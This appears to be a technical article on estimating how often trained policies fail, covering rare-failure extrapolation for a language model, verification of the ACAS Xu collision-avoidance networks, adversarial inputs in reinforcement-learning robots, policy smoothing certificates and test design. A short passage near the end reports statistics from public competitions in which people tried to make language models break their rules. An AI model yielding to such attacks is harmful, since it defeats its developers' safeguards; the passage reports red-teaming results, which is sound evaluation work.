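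The ALE method reverses the effect of the training until failures become common. At each step, it compares the log-probabilities that the original and trained models assign to every possible next token, then shifts the original model's log-probabilities away from the trained model's by *a* times the difference. Setting *a* = 0 gives the original model, and *a* = −1 gives the trained one. As *a* increases above 0, the resulting model fails more often. A scan that requires no labelling finds a value of *a* at which failures are frequent but not yet close to their maximum.

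ALE then generates 1,024 outputs at this value and labels them. In the token example, a was 4.5 and 124 outputs failed, a rate of 12%. The probabilities of the failed outputs also show how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with a. If the slope were 1.5, for instance, going from 4.5 down to −1 would reduce the rate to

12% × exp(−1.5 × 5.5) ≈ 0.003%.

This extrapolation assumes that the slope stays about the same. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count, for failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000.

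Importance sampling can also estimate the failure frequency from the same 1,024 outputs. It doesn't need a constant slope, but it can only reweight failures that occur in the sample. Reichherzer and colleagues compared the two estimates on longer programs, which can fail in several ways. For each test, they measured the share of failures in the direct count that also appeared in the amplified sample. The table gives five of their 12 results. Each estimate is divided by the direct count, so 1 is a perfect match.

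| Failures also in the amplified sample | Direct count | Extrapolation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 0.81% | 1.52 | 1.05 |

Importance sampling is the more accurate of the two when the sample contains the right failures. Otherwise, its estimate can be far too low, or far too high if a single rare failure with a large weight appears, as with the glass door. In the first row, the 95% interval for the ratio ran from 0.008 to 0.02, so a developer could not tell from it that the estimate was almost 80 times too low. Nor would a developer know the percentages in the first column without the lengthy direct count that the method is meant to replace, but a large disagreement between the two estimates is at least a warning.

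Reichherzer and colleagues tested only versions of Qwen3-8B, and their method requires the full output probabilities of both the original and the trained model. Each rate also applies to a fixed prompt, so a developer who wanted the failure frequency in use would have to average the rates over many prompts, weighted by how often users send them.

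## Can a policy pass one test and fail the other?

A policy can pass either test and fail the other. The table shows how each combination can arise for a robot crossing a room with obstacles. A policy counts as robust here if small errors in the sensor readings do not change its actions.

| | Rarely fails | Often fails |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | It keeps well away from obstacles | It always drives forward |
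| Fragile | Small errors would matter only in places it never goes | It passes close to obstacles in every run, and its sensors are noisy |

The always-forward policy takes the same action under every disturbance, but the robot hits an obstacle in every run where one is in its path. Checking the margin reveals this failure, because the margin is negative even without a disturbance.

A policy can also fail verification but rarely fail in its own runs. For example, a verifier might find that the policy drives forward when all seven distance readings are below 5 centimetres, although the robot is too wide to fit into such a space. A policy can even be fragile at inputs it meets all the time and still work, as long as its sensors are accurate enough. With less accurate sensors, it would start to fail. If noise causes a collision in 2% of the decisions near obstacles, and the robot makes 20 such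 decisions in a run, it crashes in 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33% of its runs, assuming that the errors are independent.

### A crash after five robust decisions

Checking the margin catches the always-forward policy, but a policy can obey its safety rule at every step and still crash. Suppose a cart starts 12 metres from a wall. At each step, the policy reads the distance and raises or lowers the cart's speed by one metre per step, and then the cart moves. The policy follows its safety rule, which is to brake at 5 metres or less, and accelerates at any greater distance.

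| Step | Distance before | Action | New speed | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | accelerate | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 11 | accelerate | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | accelerate | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | accelerate | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | brake | 3 | crash |

Every reading is at least one metre away from the 5-metre threshold, so an error of up to 0.9 metres would not change any of the five actions. The mistake happens at step 4, when the cart accelerates 6 metres from the wall instead of braking. The cart needs v(v − 1)/2 metres to stop from speed v. Braking at speed 3 would have taken 3 metres and left 3 to spare. After accelerating to speed 4, the cart needs 6 metres and has 2. The rule uses distance but not speed, so no check of this rule can reveal the problem.

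### ACAS Xu: from a table to 45 networks

The best-documented real example is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. It issues one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks up each advisory's score in a table with 120 million entries, one for each combination of distance, angles, speeds, time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and previous advisory. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for certified aircraft computers.

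In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a neural network to reproduce a table of scores in about a thousandth of the space. The network learned from the table instead of by trial and error, but it acts in a closed loop like any other policy. It also has a small memory, because its inputs include the previous advisory.

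In 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, this network had a near mid-air collision rate of 0.0127%, compared with 0.0155% for the table. In a near mid-air collision, the aircraft come within about 150 metres of each other horizontally with no safe vertical separation. The often-quoted figure of about 1 in 10,000 comes from these simulations.

The network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. When mapped, the first version's advisories looked much like the table's, but it had 25% more near-collisions in a new set of 10 million encounters. After two changes to the training, the near-collision rate fell to 0.0145%, practically the same as the 0.0147% for an updated table.

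Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of single decisions on a similar set of 45 networks, with 50 units in each layer instead of 45. They proved six of the properties for every network they checked. For instance, 42 networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They proved another property for 41 networks and ran out of time on four, and they reached no verdict on an eighth property. They found counterexamples to the remaining two. One set was acceptable behaviour, and the other exposed a disagreement with the table. They also tested one network's robustness around five inputs. At three of them, its advisory stayed the same under every disturbance of up to 0.1. At the other two, this held for disturbances of up to 0.025 but not 0.05.

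Two of the researchers behind these proofs later described the properties as "only sanity checks" that do not guarantee safety over time. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) illustrates the danger with a simplified system that tells a pilot to climb or descend. If the intruder is slightly above, the system advises a descent. A pilot who reacts up to three seconds late may keep following an earlier advisory to climb and end up above the intruder. The system then reverses its advice, and the same thing can happen again. Each advisory suits the situation at the time, but together they can lead to a near-collision. A rule against repeated reversals solved the problem in their model.

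### Working backwards from a collision

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the 45-network design together with the motion of both aircraft. It fixed the drone's speed at 768 km/h and the intruder's at 658 km/h, put both at the same altitude, and assumed the intruder flies straight. After 12 days of computation, the analysis had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the possible starting states. The other 9.7% are undecided because the method over-approximates what can happen.

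Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, covered the full range of speeds. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and a drone that follows every advisory exactly and immediately. These assumptions all make the system's task easier. Their method starts from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible near-collisions into about 1.27 million groups with similar positions, speeds and headings.
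2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, with rounded inputs, and keep only the states in which they issue the advisory that leads to the near-collision.
4. Repeat this until no states remain or the aircraft are more than 18.5 kilometres apart, which is outside the system's range.

A chain that reaches the fourth step's distance limit describes a complete encounter, from an ordinary start to a near-collision. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounter without rounding to check that the original networks fail too. They found the first failures in less than a minute.

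In one of these encounters, an intruder approaches from behind at about 1,200 km/h while the drone flies at 125 km/h. The drone is already clear of the intruder's path, but the system commands 47 weak right turns in a row, which turn the drone 70 degrees and back into the path. The aircraft come within 77 metres of each other, although they would have missed without the system. Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure of success, the number of near-collisions with the system compared to the number without it, can hide such cases. For example, a system that prevents a hundred collisions and causes one still scores well.

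Another encounter lasts 159 seconds, and the drone flies at 122 km/h and the intruder at 428 km/h. A few seconds before the near-collision, the intruder crosses the line directly behind the drone, and the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran think the likely cause is that the networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle that jumps from −180° to 180° at this line. An ordinary robustness check covers a small box of inputs, so it would probably miss this problem. The directions −179° and 179° are two degrees apart in the sky but 358 degrees apart as inputs, so no small box contains both.

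Bak and Tran also proved that, under their assumptions, the system with rounded inputs never has a near-collision when the drone flies at about 1,100 km/h or more. The proof does not cover the original networks, but a developer could build the rounding into the system.

### Did the simulations include the unsafe cases?

The results from Julian and colleagues' 1.5 million encounters cannot settle this question, because they tested the single large network, whereas Bak and Tran found their failures in the array of 45 networks. The published results are also totals, so they do not show how many of the large network's roughly 190 near-collisions were caused by sensor noise and how many by the policy's own choices.

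Bak and Tran therefore ran their own simulations without noise, drawing starting directions and speeds evenly from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 batches of the same size for aircraft whose altitudes were converging. The table gives all these frequencies on the same scale.

| Networks | Simulated encounters | Near-collisions per million |
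|---|---|---|
| One large network (Julian and colleagues) | 1.5 million, with sensor noise | 127 |
| 45 networks, 45 units per layer (Julian and colleagues) | 10 million, with sensor noise | 145 |
| 45 networks, 50 units per layer (Bak and Tran) | 150 million, no noise, same altitude | 11 |
| 45 networks, 50 units per layer (Bak and Tran) | 150 million, no noise, changing altitude | 0.05 |

The two studies use different kinds of encounters, so we can't conclude that noise accounts for the difference between 145 and 11. In the tests by Julian and colleagues, more than half of the encounters were close enough to trigger an alert. In Bak and Tran's study, the aircraft start more than 18 kilometres apart with random headings, so most of them would miss each other without any system.

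In every failure found by the simulations at equal altitude, the intruder was flying at more than 1,000 km/h and the drone at no more than 500 km/h. None of the 150 million runs produced a failure like the one with an intruder at 428 km/h, or another that Bak and Tran had found with a drone at 967 km/h. These cases lie within the range of starting conditions that the simulations sampled, but they are so rare there that random sampling missed them.

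### Robots that never crashed in testing

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two kinds of test on policies trained by reinforcement learning. They trained thousands of policies, but most of their comparisons use between four and 25. Their main measure, the Adversarial Rate, is a violation rate. They also calculate it for each part of the input domain to show where the dangerous inputs lie.

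Their simpler environment, Jumping World, is a grid with randomly placed obstacles. The policy senses whether each of the four neighbouring cells is blocked, but its reading of its own position can be off by up to half a cell in each direction. The safety rule is not to move into a blocked cell. Moves always succeed, and the rule covers every possible collision, so an Adversarial Rate of zero would prove the policy never crashes. Checking single decisions is enough here, unlike in the cart example, because nothing carries over from one move to the next.

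Corsi and colleagues tested 25 policies, taken from five points in each of five training runs. Each policy ran for 500 episodes, or about 120,000 moves, and none crashed. Yet the average Adversarial Rate was between 0.05% and 0.09%, depending on the training run. If the test inputs had been spread evenly over the domain, a rate of 0.09% would have produced about 100 crashes. The dangerous inputs cluster in small regions, and the policies evidently entered those regions much less often than the regions' size would suggest.

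To find out whether the dangerous inputs matter in practice, the researchers ran the policies from starting points close to those inputs. In Jumping World, between 1.1% and 2.1% of these runs ended in a crash, a share they call the Adversarial Collision Rate. They conclude that the policies were unsafe to deploy. The original test result is consistent with this, because 500 episodes without a crash only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.6% of episodes end in one.

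The effect was larger for simulated TurtleBot 4 robots, which steer using 15 distance readings. The table gives the ranges for five policies trained with the algorithm PPO and four trained with TD3.

| Measure | PPO | TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions from ordinary starts | 1–2% | 1–2% |
| Adversarial Rate | 0.8–2.8% | 1.0–6.5% |
| Collisions from starts near violating inputs | 17–23% | 12–34% |

The robots crashed more often from these starts mainly because of the individual policy, not because the starts were hopeless for any policy, as when an obstacle is too close to avoid. Corsi and colleagues tested this by starting four of the PPO policies near the violating inputs of the fifth. These four crashed in only 1–3% of runs, about as often as from ordinary starts. A developer therefore cannot check one policy and assume that another from the same training setup has the same weak spots. Even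 within one training run, the dangerous regions moved from one snapshot to the next.

Success rates also did not show an effect of network size. Among robot navigation policies that passed the same performance threshold, the average Adversarial Rate rose from 1.69% for the smallest networks to 4.59% for the largest. Each average covers only four policies, and the results for the smaller networks varied widely.

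Corsi and colleagues did not measure how often the policies reach the dangerous regions on their own, so the collision rates near violating inputs are not failure frequencies.

### Unrealistic inputs or an incomplete test?

One explanation for such disagreements is that worst-case checks exaggerate the danger by including situations that rarely arise. The failures in Bak and Tran's simulations fit this explanation. Airliners usually cruise at around 900 km/h, so a slow drone will rarely meet an intruder at its own altitude flying faster than 1,000 km/h. The networks are also an early prototype. The versions of ACAS X that regulators have accepted use optimized tables, and compressing those tables with neural networks is still a subject of research, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025).

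The inputs that cause these failures are hard to dismiss as artificial. The encounter between a drone at 122 km/h and an intruder at 428 km/h involves ordinary speeds. It starts with the aircraft out of range of each other, so the system's own advisories lead to the failure. In Jumping World, the position errors that trigger violations are no larger than the noise the policy always faces.

The other explanation is that the test distribution leaves out situations that matter, which makes the failure frequencies too low. Developers of collision-avoidance systems draw simulated encounters from statistical models of air traffic. One widely used group of models is based on nine months of radar data from much of the continental United States. Katz and colleagues warn in a 2025 review that there may be too little data for new types of aircraft, in which case developers have to rely on expert judgement.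 For example, a model based on past traffic may contain few encounters between a slow drone and a light aircraft, even if they later become common.

Bak and Tran found no failures involving an intruder below 900 km/h in 150 million simulated runs at equal altitude. The 95% upper bound on the frequency of such failures is therefore 3 in 150 million, or 2 in 100 million, when starts are drawn evenly from the operating range. If some starts are up to 1,000 times as common in real traffic as in the simulation, the bound rises to 2 in 100,000. The simulations can therefore rule out frequent failures of this kind in real traffic only if we know roughly how that traffic differs from an even spread.

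## Can one measurement cover both disturbed inputs and the policy's own histories?

One measurement can partly cover both. If a developer disturbs the observations throughout an episode, the outcome reflects both the disturbances and the histories that follow from them. Covering every disturbance within a limit is difficult because a test can try only some of them.

### A guarantee for whole episodes

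Kumar, Levine and Feizi developed a method for this in 2021, called policy smoothing. The developer adds random noise to every observation before it reaches the policy, in use as well as in testing. Since the policy already receives noisy observations, a disturbance much smaller than the noise can't change the probability of any outcome by much. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, calculate a guarantee in four steps:

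1. Run the policy for m episodes with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every observation, and record each episode's return, which is its total reward.
2. For each value C, take the share of episodes with a return of at least C and subtract √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). With confidence 1 − δ, the results P(C) are lower bounds on the true probabilities.
3. Choose a budget τ for the disturbance. To measure a disturbance, square the changes to all the numbers in all the observations, add them up and take the square root. For every disturbance within the budget, the probability of a return of at least C is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(C)) − τ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
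4. Combine these probabilities into a lower bound on the average return. Suppose the possible returns are 0, 100 and 200. If the probability of at least 100 is 0.8 or more, and that of 200 is 0.5 or more, the average is at least 100 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.5 = 130.

With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the second step subtracts about 1.4 percentage points.

The third step assumes the worst about how the policy reacts to noise. Suppose the policy succeeds in 90% of noisy episodes. In the worst case, it fails exactly when the noise in one direction exceeds 1.28σ, and an attacker pushes the observations in that direction. After a push of σ, any noise above 0.28σ in that direction causes failure, so the success probability falls to 61%. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, implies that a push of this size cannot reduce a 90% success probability any further. Kumar and colleagues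 extended the argument to attackers who spread the disturbance over many steps and react to what has happened so far.

Such a certificate can also bound a failure frequency. Wang and colleagues use a version of Pong in which an episode is a single round, so the average return is the win rate. A developer could likewise set the return to 1 for an episode without a failure and to 0 otherwise. If a policy completes 2,995 noisy episodes without a failure, its failure frequency under that noise is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The table shows how this bound grows with the budget.

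| Budget τ | Upper bound on failure frequency |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.5σ | 0.5% |
| σ | 1.8% |
| 2σ | 13.8% |
| 3σ | 46.4% |

These bounds cover the policy's own histories and every disturbance within the budget, but the budget limits the total disturbance over the whole episode. In CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, an episode has up to 200 steps, each with four observed numbers. An error of 0.02 in every number over 200 steps has an ℓ2 norm of 0.02 × √800 ≈ 0.57. This is almost 3σ at σ = 0.2, the lowest noise level for which Wang and colleagues report CartPole certificates. Policy smoothing is therefore better suited to brief disturbances than to a sensor that is always slightly off.

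The guarantee also applies only to the policy with the added noise, which usually performs worse than the same policy without it. If the developer switches the noise off, the policy may behave differently.

The training method CAMP reduces this problem. Noise changes the policy's action most easily when the two highest scores are close together, so CAMP penalizes small gaps between them. Adding this penalty to the ordinary training objective made the network overestimate its scores. Wang and colleagues therefore train one network without the penalty and a second to imitate the first one's choices while keeping the gaps large.

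CAMP consistently gave higher certified returns than ordinary training on noisy observations in CartPole, a highway simulator and three Atari games. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy episodes. The largest gain was in a version of CartPole where the policy sees the last five observations. With σ = 0.4, CAMP doubled the certified return there for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The gains in the Atari games were smaller, and training with CAMP took about twice as long in most environments.

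When Wang and colleagues attacked the policies, the returns stayed above the certified values. This gap doesn't show that the certificates are too pessimistic, because the attacks started using their budget at the first step instead of saving it for the most damaging moments.

### High returns and safe behaviour

Most of these certificates concern the return, and Wu and colleagues object that rewards usually mix safety with efficiency. In one of their driving scenarios, a car receives 0.5 for high speed, 0.1 for staying in the rightmost lane, and −1 for hitting another vehicle or coming too close to one. If these rewards apply at every step, a car that drives fast for 15 steps and has one near miss gets 15 × 0.5 − 1 = 6.5, while a slow car that stays safely in the right lane gets 1.5. So a certified average return of 6 does not rule out a near miss in every episode.

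Giving more weight to bad episodes helps somewhat. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, replace the average return with

(1/β) × ln E[exp(β × return)],

where β is negative and E stands for the average over episodes. This is roughly the average return minus |β|/2 times its variance. Suppose a policy's return is 10 in 99% of episodes and 0 in the other 1%. The average is 9.9, but with β = −0.6 the new measure is only about 7.3.

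To certify this measure, Li and colleagues consider every probability distribution over episodes that is close enough to the undisturbed one. This includes all the distributions an attacker could cause, and some that no attacker could. When the budget τ limits the sum of the absolute changes, the relevant distance is the largest change in the probability of any event, which is at most

2Φ(τ/(2σ)) − 1.

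In the Lunar Lander experiment, σ was 0.05 and the budgets went up to 1. A budget of 0.2 already allows a distance of 0.95, so nearly all the probability could move to the worst episodes. At larger budgets, the certificate depends almost entirely on the policy's worst returns.

Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certificates than policies trained for the average return, especially at large budgets. In Lunar Lander, the certificates improved as the β used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then got worse at −0.8.

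Li and colleagues explain this pattern with the example of a machine that gradually wears out. Maintenance costs 2, but a repair at the last of ten levels of wear costs 5. The best policy does maintenance once wear reaches a threshold. A cautious policy sets this threshold lower, so a misread level of wear is less likely to change the decision. A policy that is too cautious adds the cost of maintenance the machine doesn't need.

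Their proof assumes that the disturbance affects only the first observation. They argue that this captures long-term effects, since the first action influences the rest of the episode. But the proof does not cover an attacker who waits until the spacecraft is about to touch down.

### Following sets of states through the closed loop

Wu and colleagues certify safety itself, using a deterministic simulator and a known starting state. Their program follows every action that a disturbance of up to ε could cause at each step. If no branch reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, the policy is safe for that ε, and the program tries a larger one. A disturbance can usually cause only a few different actions at each step, so over ten steps the program explored less than 0.01% of the full tree of action sequences.

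The checks covered horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps, so a crash at step 16 would not count. Each certificate also covers only one starting state. A developer could repeat the check for randomly drawn starting states. Allowing for sampling error, the share left without a certificate would be an upper bound on how often any attack within ε could cause a failure within the horizon.

Closed-loop reachability follows a whole set of states instead of a single one. For example, the cart brakes only when it is 5 metres or less from the wall. Suppose it starts at rest, between 11.5 and 12.5 metres away. After three steps, its speed is 3 and its distance is between 5.5 and 6.5 metres, so it accelerates again. Its speed is then 4 and its distance is between 1.5 and 2.5 metres. Braking reduces the speed to 3, which is still enough to hit the wall, so every start in the range leads to a crash.

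The same calculation can include sensor errors. If the distance reading can be off by 0.6 metres, the cart may read 4.9 metres when it is 5.5 metres away and brake one step earlier. The program must therefore follow both actions. One of them still leads to a crash, so the program reports that a crash is possible, however rarely the sensor makes such an error.

The ACAS Xu analyses also gave yes-or-no answers of this kind. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, pointed out that such an analysis marks a system as unsafe even if the probability of reaching an unsafe state is extremely low. Their method calculates an upper bound on this probability:

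1. Divide the possible states into cells, and use a verifier to find every action the policy can take somewhere in each cell.
2. Give each cell that overlaps the unsafe region a failure probability of 1, and every other cell a provisional value of 0.
3. For each action in a cell, list the possible random outcomes and the cells they can lead to. Assign the whole probability of each outcome to the most dangerous of these cells.
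4. Give the cell the failure probability of its worst action, and repeat until the values stop changing.

They illustrate this with a slippery world that has a pit in the middle. An agent that tries to move up succeeds 70% of the time and slips in each of the other three directions 10% of the time. Suppose that moving up leads to cells with failure probabilities of 0% or 2%, slipping left to cells with 3% or 13%, slipping right to cells with 12% or 13%, and slipping down to a cell with 0%. The upper bound is

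0.7 × 2% + 0.1 × (13% + 13% + 0%) = 4%.

If the safer cell were used in each case, the result would be only 1.5%. Smaller cells narrow this gap but take more computation, so Katz and colleagues split cells mainly where the policy's action changes or where the neighbouring probabilities differ widely.

They applied the method to networks that tell a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. In their model, the aircraft responds a second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time after an advisory. Finding the possible advisories took about 11 minutes with adaptive cells, compared with an estimated four and a half hours with small cells everywhere.

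The networks in this model receive exact readings. To include sensor errors, a developer could have the verifier check a slightly larger region around each cell. This would bound the failure probability for random aircraft movements combined with the worst sensor errors. Weighting the starting cells by how often they occur would turn that bound into an upper bound on the failure frequency. The bound would be looser, because the networks could choose more actions across the larger regions.

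In the worst case, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The collision-avoidance networks have four continuous inputs, but a policy with memory would also need cells for its hidden state. Splitting the range of each of 32 hidden numbers in half would already give 2³² cells, or about 4.3 billion.

### Failure frequency at several noise levels

Developers can also measure the failure frequency at several noise levels without a model of the environment or access to the network. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for buyers who can only send observations to a vendor's policy and receive actions. The test adds noise to the observations, the actions or both, and measures the failure frequency at every combination of noise levels. Each measurement covers the histories that arise at those noise levels.

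The experiments covered three simulated environments and four training algorithms, with 10,000 episodes for each setting. Two of the algorithms, PPO and TRPO, are standard, and the other two are their Lagrangian versions, which add a penalty for safety costs that adjusts itself during training. An episode fails if the policy misses its goal or if its safety costs total more than 100. A policy passes at a noise level if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure frequency is at most 5%. The bounds hold for all the noise levels in a grid together with 90% confidence.

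Counting both safety violations and task failures matters because noise can reduce one while increasing the other. In an environment where a four-legged robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit, the TRPO policy broke the safety budget in 99.8% of episodes without noise and in none with Gaussian noise of 0.05 on the observations. But the same noise raised its task failure rate from 1.5% to 93.6%, which a safety test alone would not measure.

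The table gives the failure frequencies for SafetyPointGoal, in which a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The noise is Gaussian with a level of 0.10, scaled to the range of each observation or action.

| Policy | No noise | Noise on actions | Noise on observations | Noise on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.60% | 10.37% | 45.83% | 47.90% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.75% | 8.10% | 78.58% | 78.65% |
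| TRPO | 12.28% | 11.81% | 37.61% | 37.92% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.87% | 2.96% | 67.39% | 68.15% |

Of the four policies, TRPO-Lagrangian fails least often without noise and is the only one that passes. With noise on both observations and actions, it fails much more often than TRPO, which fails most often without noise. Nearly all of the increase comes from the observation noise. So if the real sensors are this noisy, a failure frequency measured with clean sensors would be a poor guide for choosing between these two policies.

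The order reverses because, with noise on both, TRPO-Lagrangian misses its goal in 63.1% of episodes and TRPO in 21.6%. But TRPO-Lagrangian still exceeds the safety budget less often, in 15.1% of episodes compared with 21.9%, so it may remain the better choice if a missed goal is merely inconvenient and a safety violation is dangerous.

The grid does not measure failure frequency between its points. TRPO-Lagrangian passes with no noise on its observations but fails in 38.9% of episodes with Gaussian noise of 0.05. It stops passing at some noise level between 0 and 0.05, so a buyer with sensor noise of 0.01 would need another test.

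GS and colleagues also tested what they call adversarial noise, limiting each change to 0.03 or 0.06, but they do not explain how they chose the changes within these limits. With a limit of 0.06 on both observations and actions, TRPO-Lagrangian failed in 2.85% of episodes, about the same as without noise. This does not show that the policy can withstand an attack. Uniform noise of 0.05 on the observations alone raised its failure frequency to 25.2%. If both kinds of noise use the same scale, an attacker with a limit of 0.06 could imitate the uniform noise and cause far more failures than the adversarial test did.

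Even a better attack would not give a worst-case guarantee. The Clopper–Pearson bound accounts only for the sampling error from running 10,000 episodes with one attack, and another attack may be more harmful. Policy smoothing avoids this problem because its proof covers every disturbance within the budget.

The test also uses Hoeffding's inequality to produce lower bounds on the average reward. For TRPO-Lagrangian on SafetyPointGoal without noise, the average reward was 21.72 and the lower bound was −278.27. The gap of 300 implies that GS and colleagues assumed a reward range of 20,000. Reducing the gap to 1 with the same range would take 900 million episodes. With a range of 100, if they could justify it, 10,000 episodes would give a gap of 1.5. The gap of 300 matters less for the four-legged robot, where TRPO-Lagrangian's average reward was 2,863 and the lower bound was 2,563.

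Real use can also differ from the test in ways other than noise. In an environment with a simulated car, TRPO-Lagrangian failed in 4.6% of episodes without noise. Changing the car's mass and friction by 25% made little difference, but a mild change to the layout raised the failure frequency to 18.9%.

GS and colleagues trained only one policy with each algorithm in each environment, so these figures describe individual policies, and another training run could produce a different order. The results also depend heavily on the safety budget. On SafetyPointGoal, the upper bound for TRPO-Lagrangian averages 3.3% over the nine adversarial settings with a budget of 100, but it would average 47.5% with a budget of 25.

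## Which measurement fits which decision?

The right measurement depends first on what is uncertain. If a sensor is inaccurate, the current input is uncertain, and a robustness check can cover that uncertainty. If a robot may have reached a doorway by many routes, the preceding interaction is uncertain, so the method has to cover histories. The right measurement also depends on whether an opponent can choose the disturbance, because an opponent will look for the rare inputs that make the policy fail.

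The cost of a failure determines how rare failures have to be. A delivery robot that earns €1 per trip and does €5,000 of damage in a crash pays off only if it crashes less than about once in 5,000 trips. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 trips without a crash. If a crash costs €50 million, the same test takes about 150 million trips, so the developer will need a proof or a weighted test for rare failures.

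Some methods also require access that the developer may not have. An overview by the Stanford AI Lab distinguishes white-box methods, which use knowledge of the system's design, from black-box methods, which only observe its behaviour. White-box methods can give more confidence but are harder to apply to large networks. Black-box methods can work with very little access. In one study, researchers found failures of an aircraft collision-avoidance system while controlling only the seed of a random number generator. Estimating the probability of failure also requires a model of how likely each disturbance is, which developers build from expert knowledge or data.

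| Method | Uncertainty covered | Covers an opponent? | Can exclude every failure? | Needs | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness check | Current input or a short sequence | Yes, within ε | Only at the decision checked | Network weights | No change of up to ε triggers the undesired action here |
| Closed-loop analysis | Inputs and preceding interaction | If the model includes one | Yes, within the model | Weights and a model of the environment | No run from these starts fails within T steps |
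| Probabilistic model checking | Preceding interaction | If the model includes one | Only if the result is zero | A model with probabilities | The failure probability in the model is p |
| Policy smoothing | Inputs throughout an episode | Yes, within the budget | No | Realistic runs, and added noise in use | At most p of episodes fail under any disturbance within the budget |
| Share of feasible histories | Preceding interaction | No | No | A simulator and access to hidden states | About x% of feasible memories lead to a violation, with equal weights |
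| Running the policy | Preceding interaction and any noise in the test | No | No | Realistic runs | At most p of episodes fail under the test conditions |

### A collision avoider with a known sensor error

Collision-avoidance systems estimate the direction of another aircraft from the strength and phase of its radio signal. Katz and colleagues note in their 2025 review that direction is difficult to estimate this way and that the errors in the estimates are correlated over time. The altitude the other aircraft transmits also contains a rounding error.

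Rounding error has a firm limit, so ε is easy to choose. If altitudes are rounded to the nearest 100 feet, an ε of 50 feet covers every rounding error. Errors in direction may have no such limit. If they follow a normal distribution and ε is three standard deviations, 0.27% of readings fall outside the box. With one reading per second and independent errors, about 15% of one-minute encounters contain at least one such reading. An ε of five standard deviations reduces this to about 0.003%, but the larger box is harder to verify.

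Correlation between errors affects the failure frequency but not the robustness check, which covers every combination of errors within the limits. Suppose the error in direction has a standard deviation of 8°. If the errors are independent, the average of 16 readings is typically off by 2°, but if the same error persists through all 16, the average is typically off by 8°. A simulation with independent noise could therefore make the system look safer than it is.

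For deciding whether to deploy, the most useful figure is the failure frequency per encounter, simulated with realistic, correlated errors. The developer should add a closed-loop analysis, since aircraft motion is well understood and random encounters can miss rare failures. Flight experience accumulates too slowly to replace either. Katz and colleagues estimate that passenger and cargo jets currently have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take almost two billion hours without a collision, or about 26 years of the world's jet traffic. Even then, the result would apply to air traffic control and collision avoidance together.

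### A system whose inputs an attacker can alter

If one in ten million inputs within ε makes a policy choose the undesired action, a test with a million random disturbances has about a 90% chance of finding none of them. An attacker who has the network's weights can search for such an input directly, as a verifier does. The developer therefore needs a robustness certificate or, if the attacker can interfere throughout an episode, a guarantee such as the one policy smoothing provides.

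The limit ε has to match what the attacker can change. An attacker who controls the connection between sensor and policy can send any reading, and few policies are safe for every reading, so it is better to change the system. For example, aircraft broadcast their positions from satellite navigation, but a collision-avoidance system must check a broadcast against a transponder reply before using it. An attacker who can fake only the broadcast could then shift the position only as far as the check tolerates, which gives the developer a value for ε.

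Without a proof, a developer can invite people to attack the system, but their success rate is hard to interpret. The security startup Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including results from competitions in which people try to make language models break their rules. Of 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had any success, but those who did averaged 133 successes each. The 2.8% rate depends on who took part, and a skilled attacker could succeed much more often.

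### A robot with a long memory and partial sight

For a hospital delivery robot that sees only a few metres ahead and carries its hidden state through an eight-hour shift, the main uncertainty is what happened earlier in the shift. The developer should therefore measure failure frequency over whole shifts. Tests that reset the hidden state every ten minutes would never produce the hidden states that arise in the seventh hour.

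Whole shifts give fewer independent results than separate deliveries. If 2,995 ten-minute deliveries without a failure come from 62 continuous shifts, the developer has only 62 independent results. The developer can then conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 4.7% of shifts contain a failure, not that fewer than 0.1% of deliveries fail.

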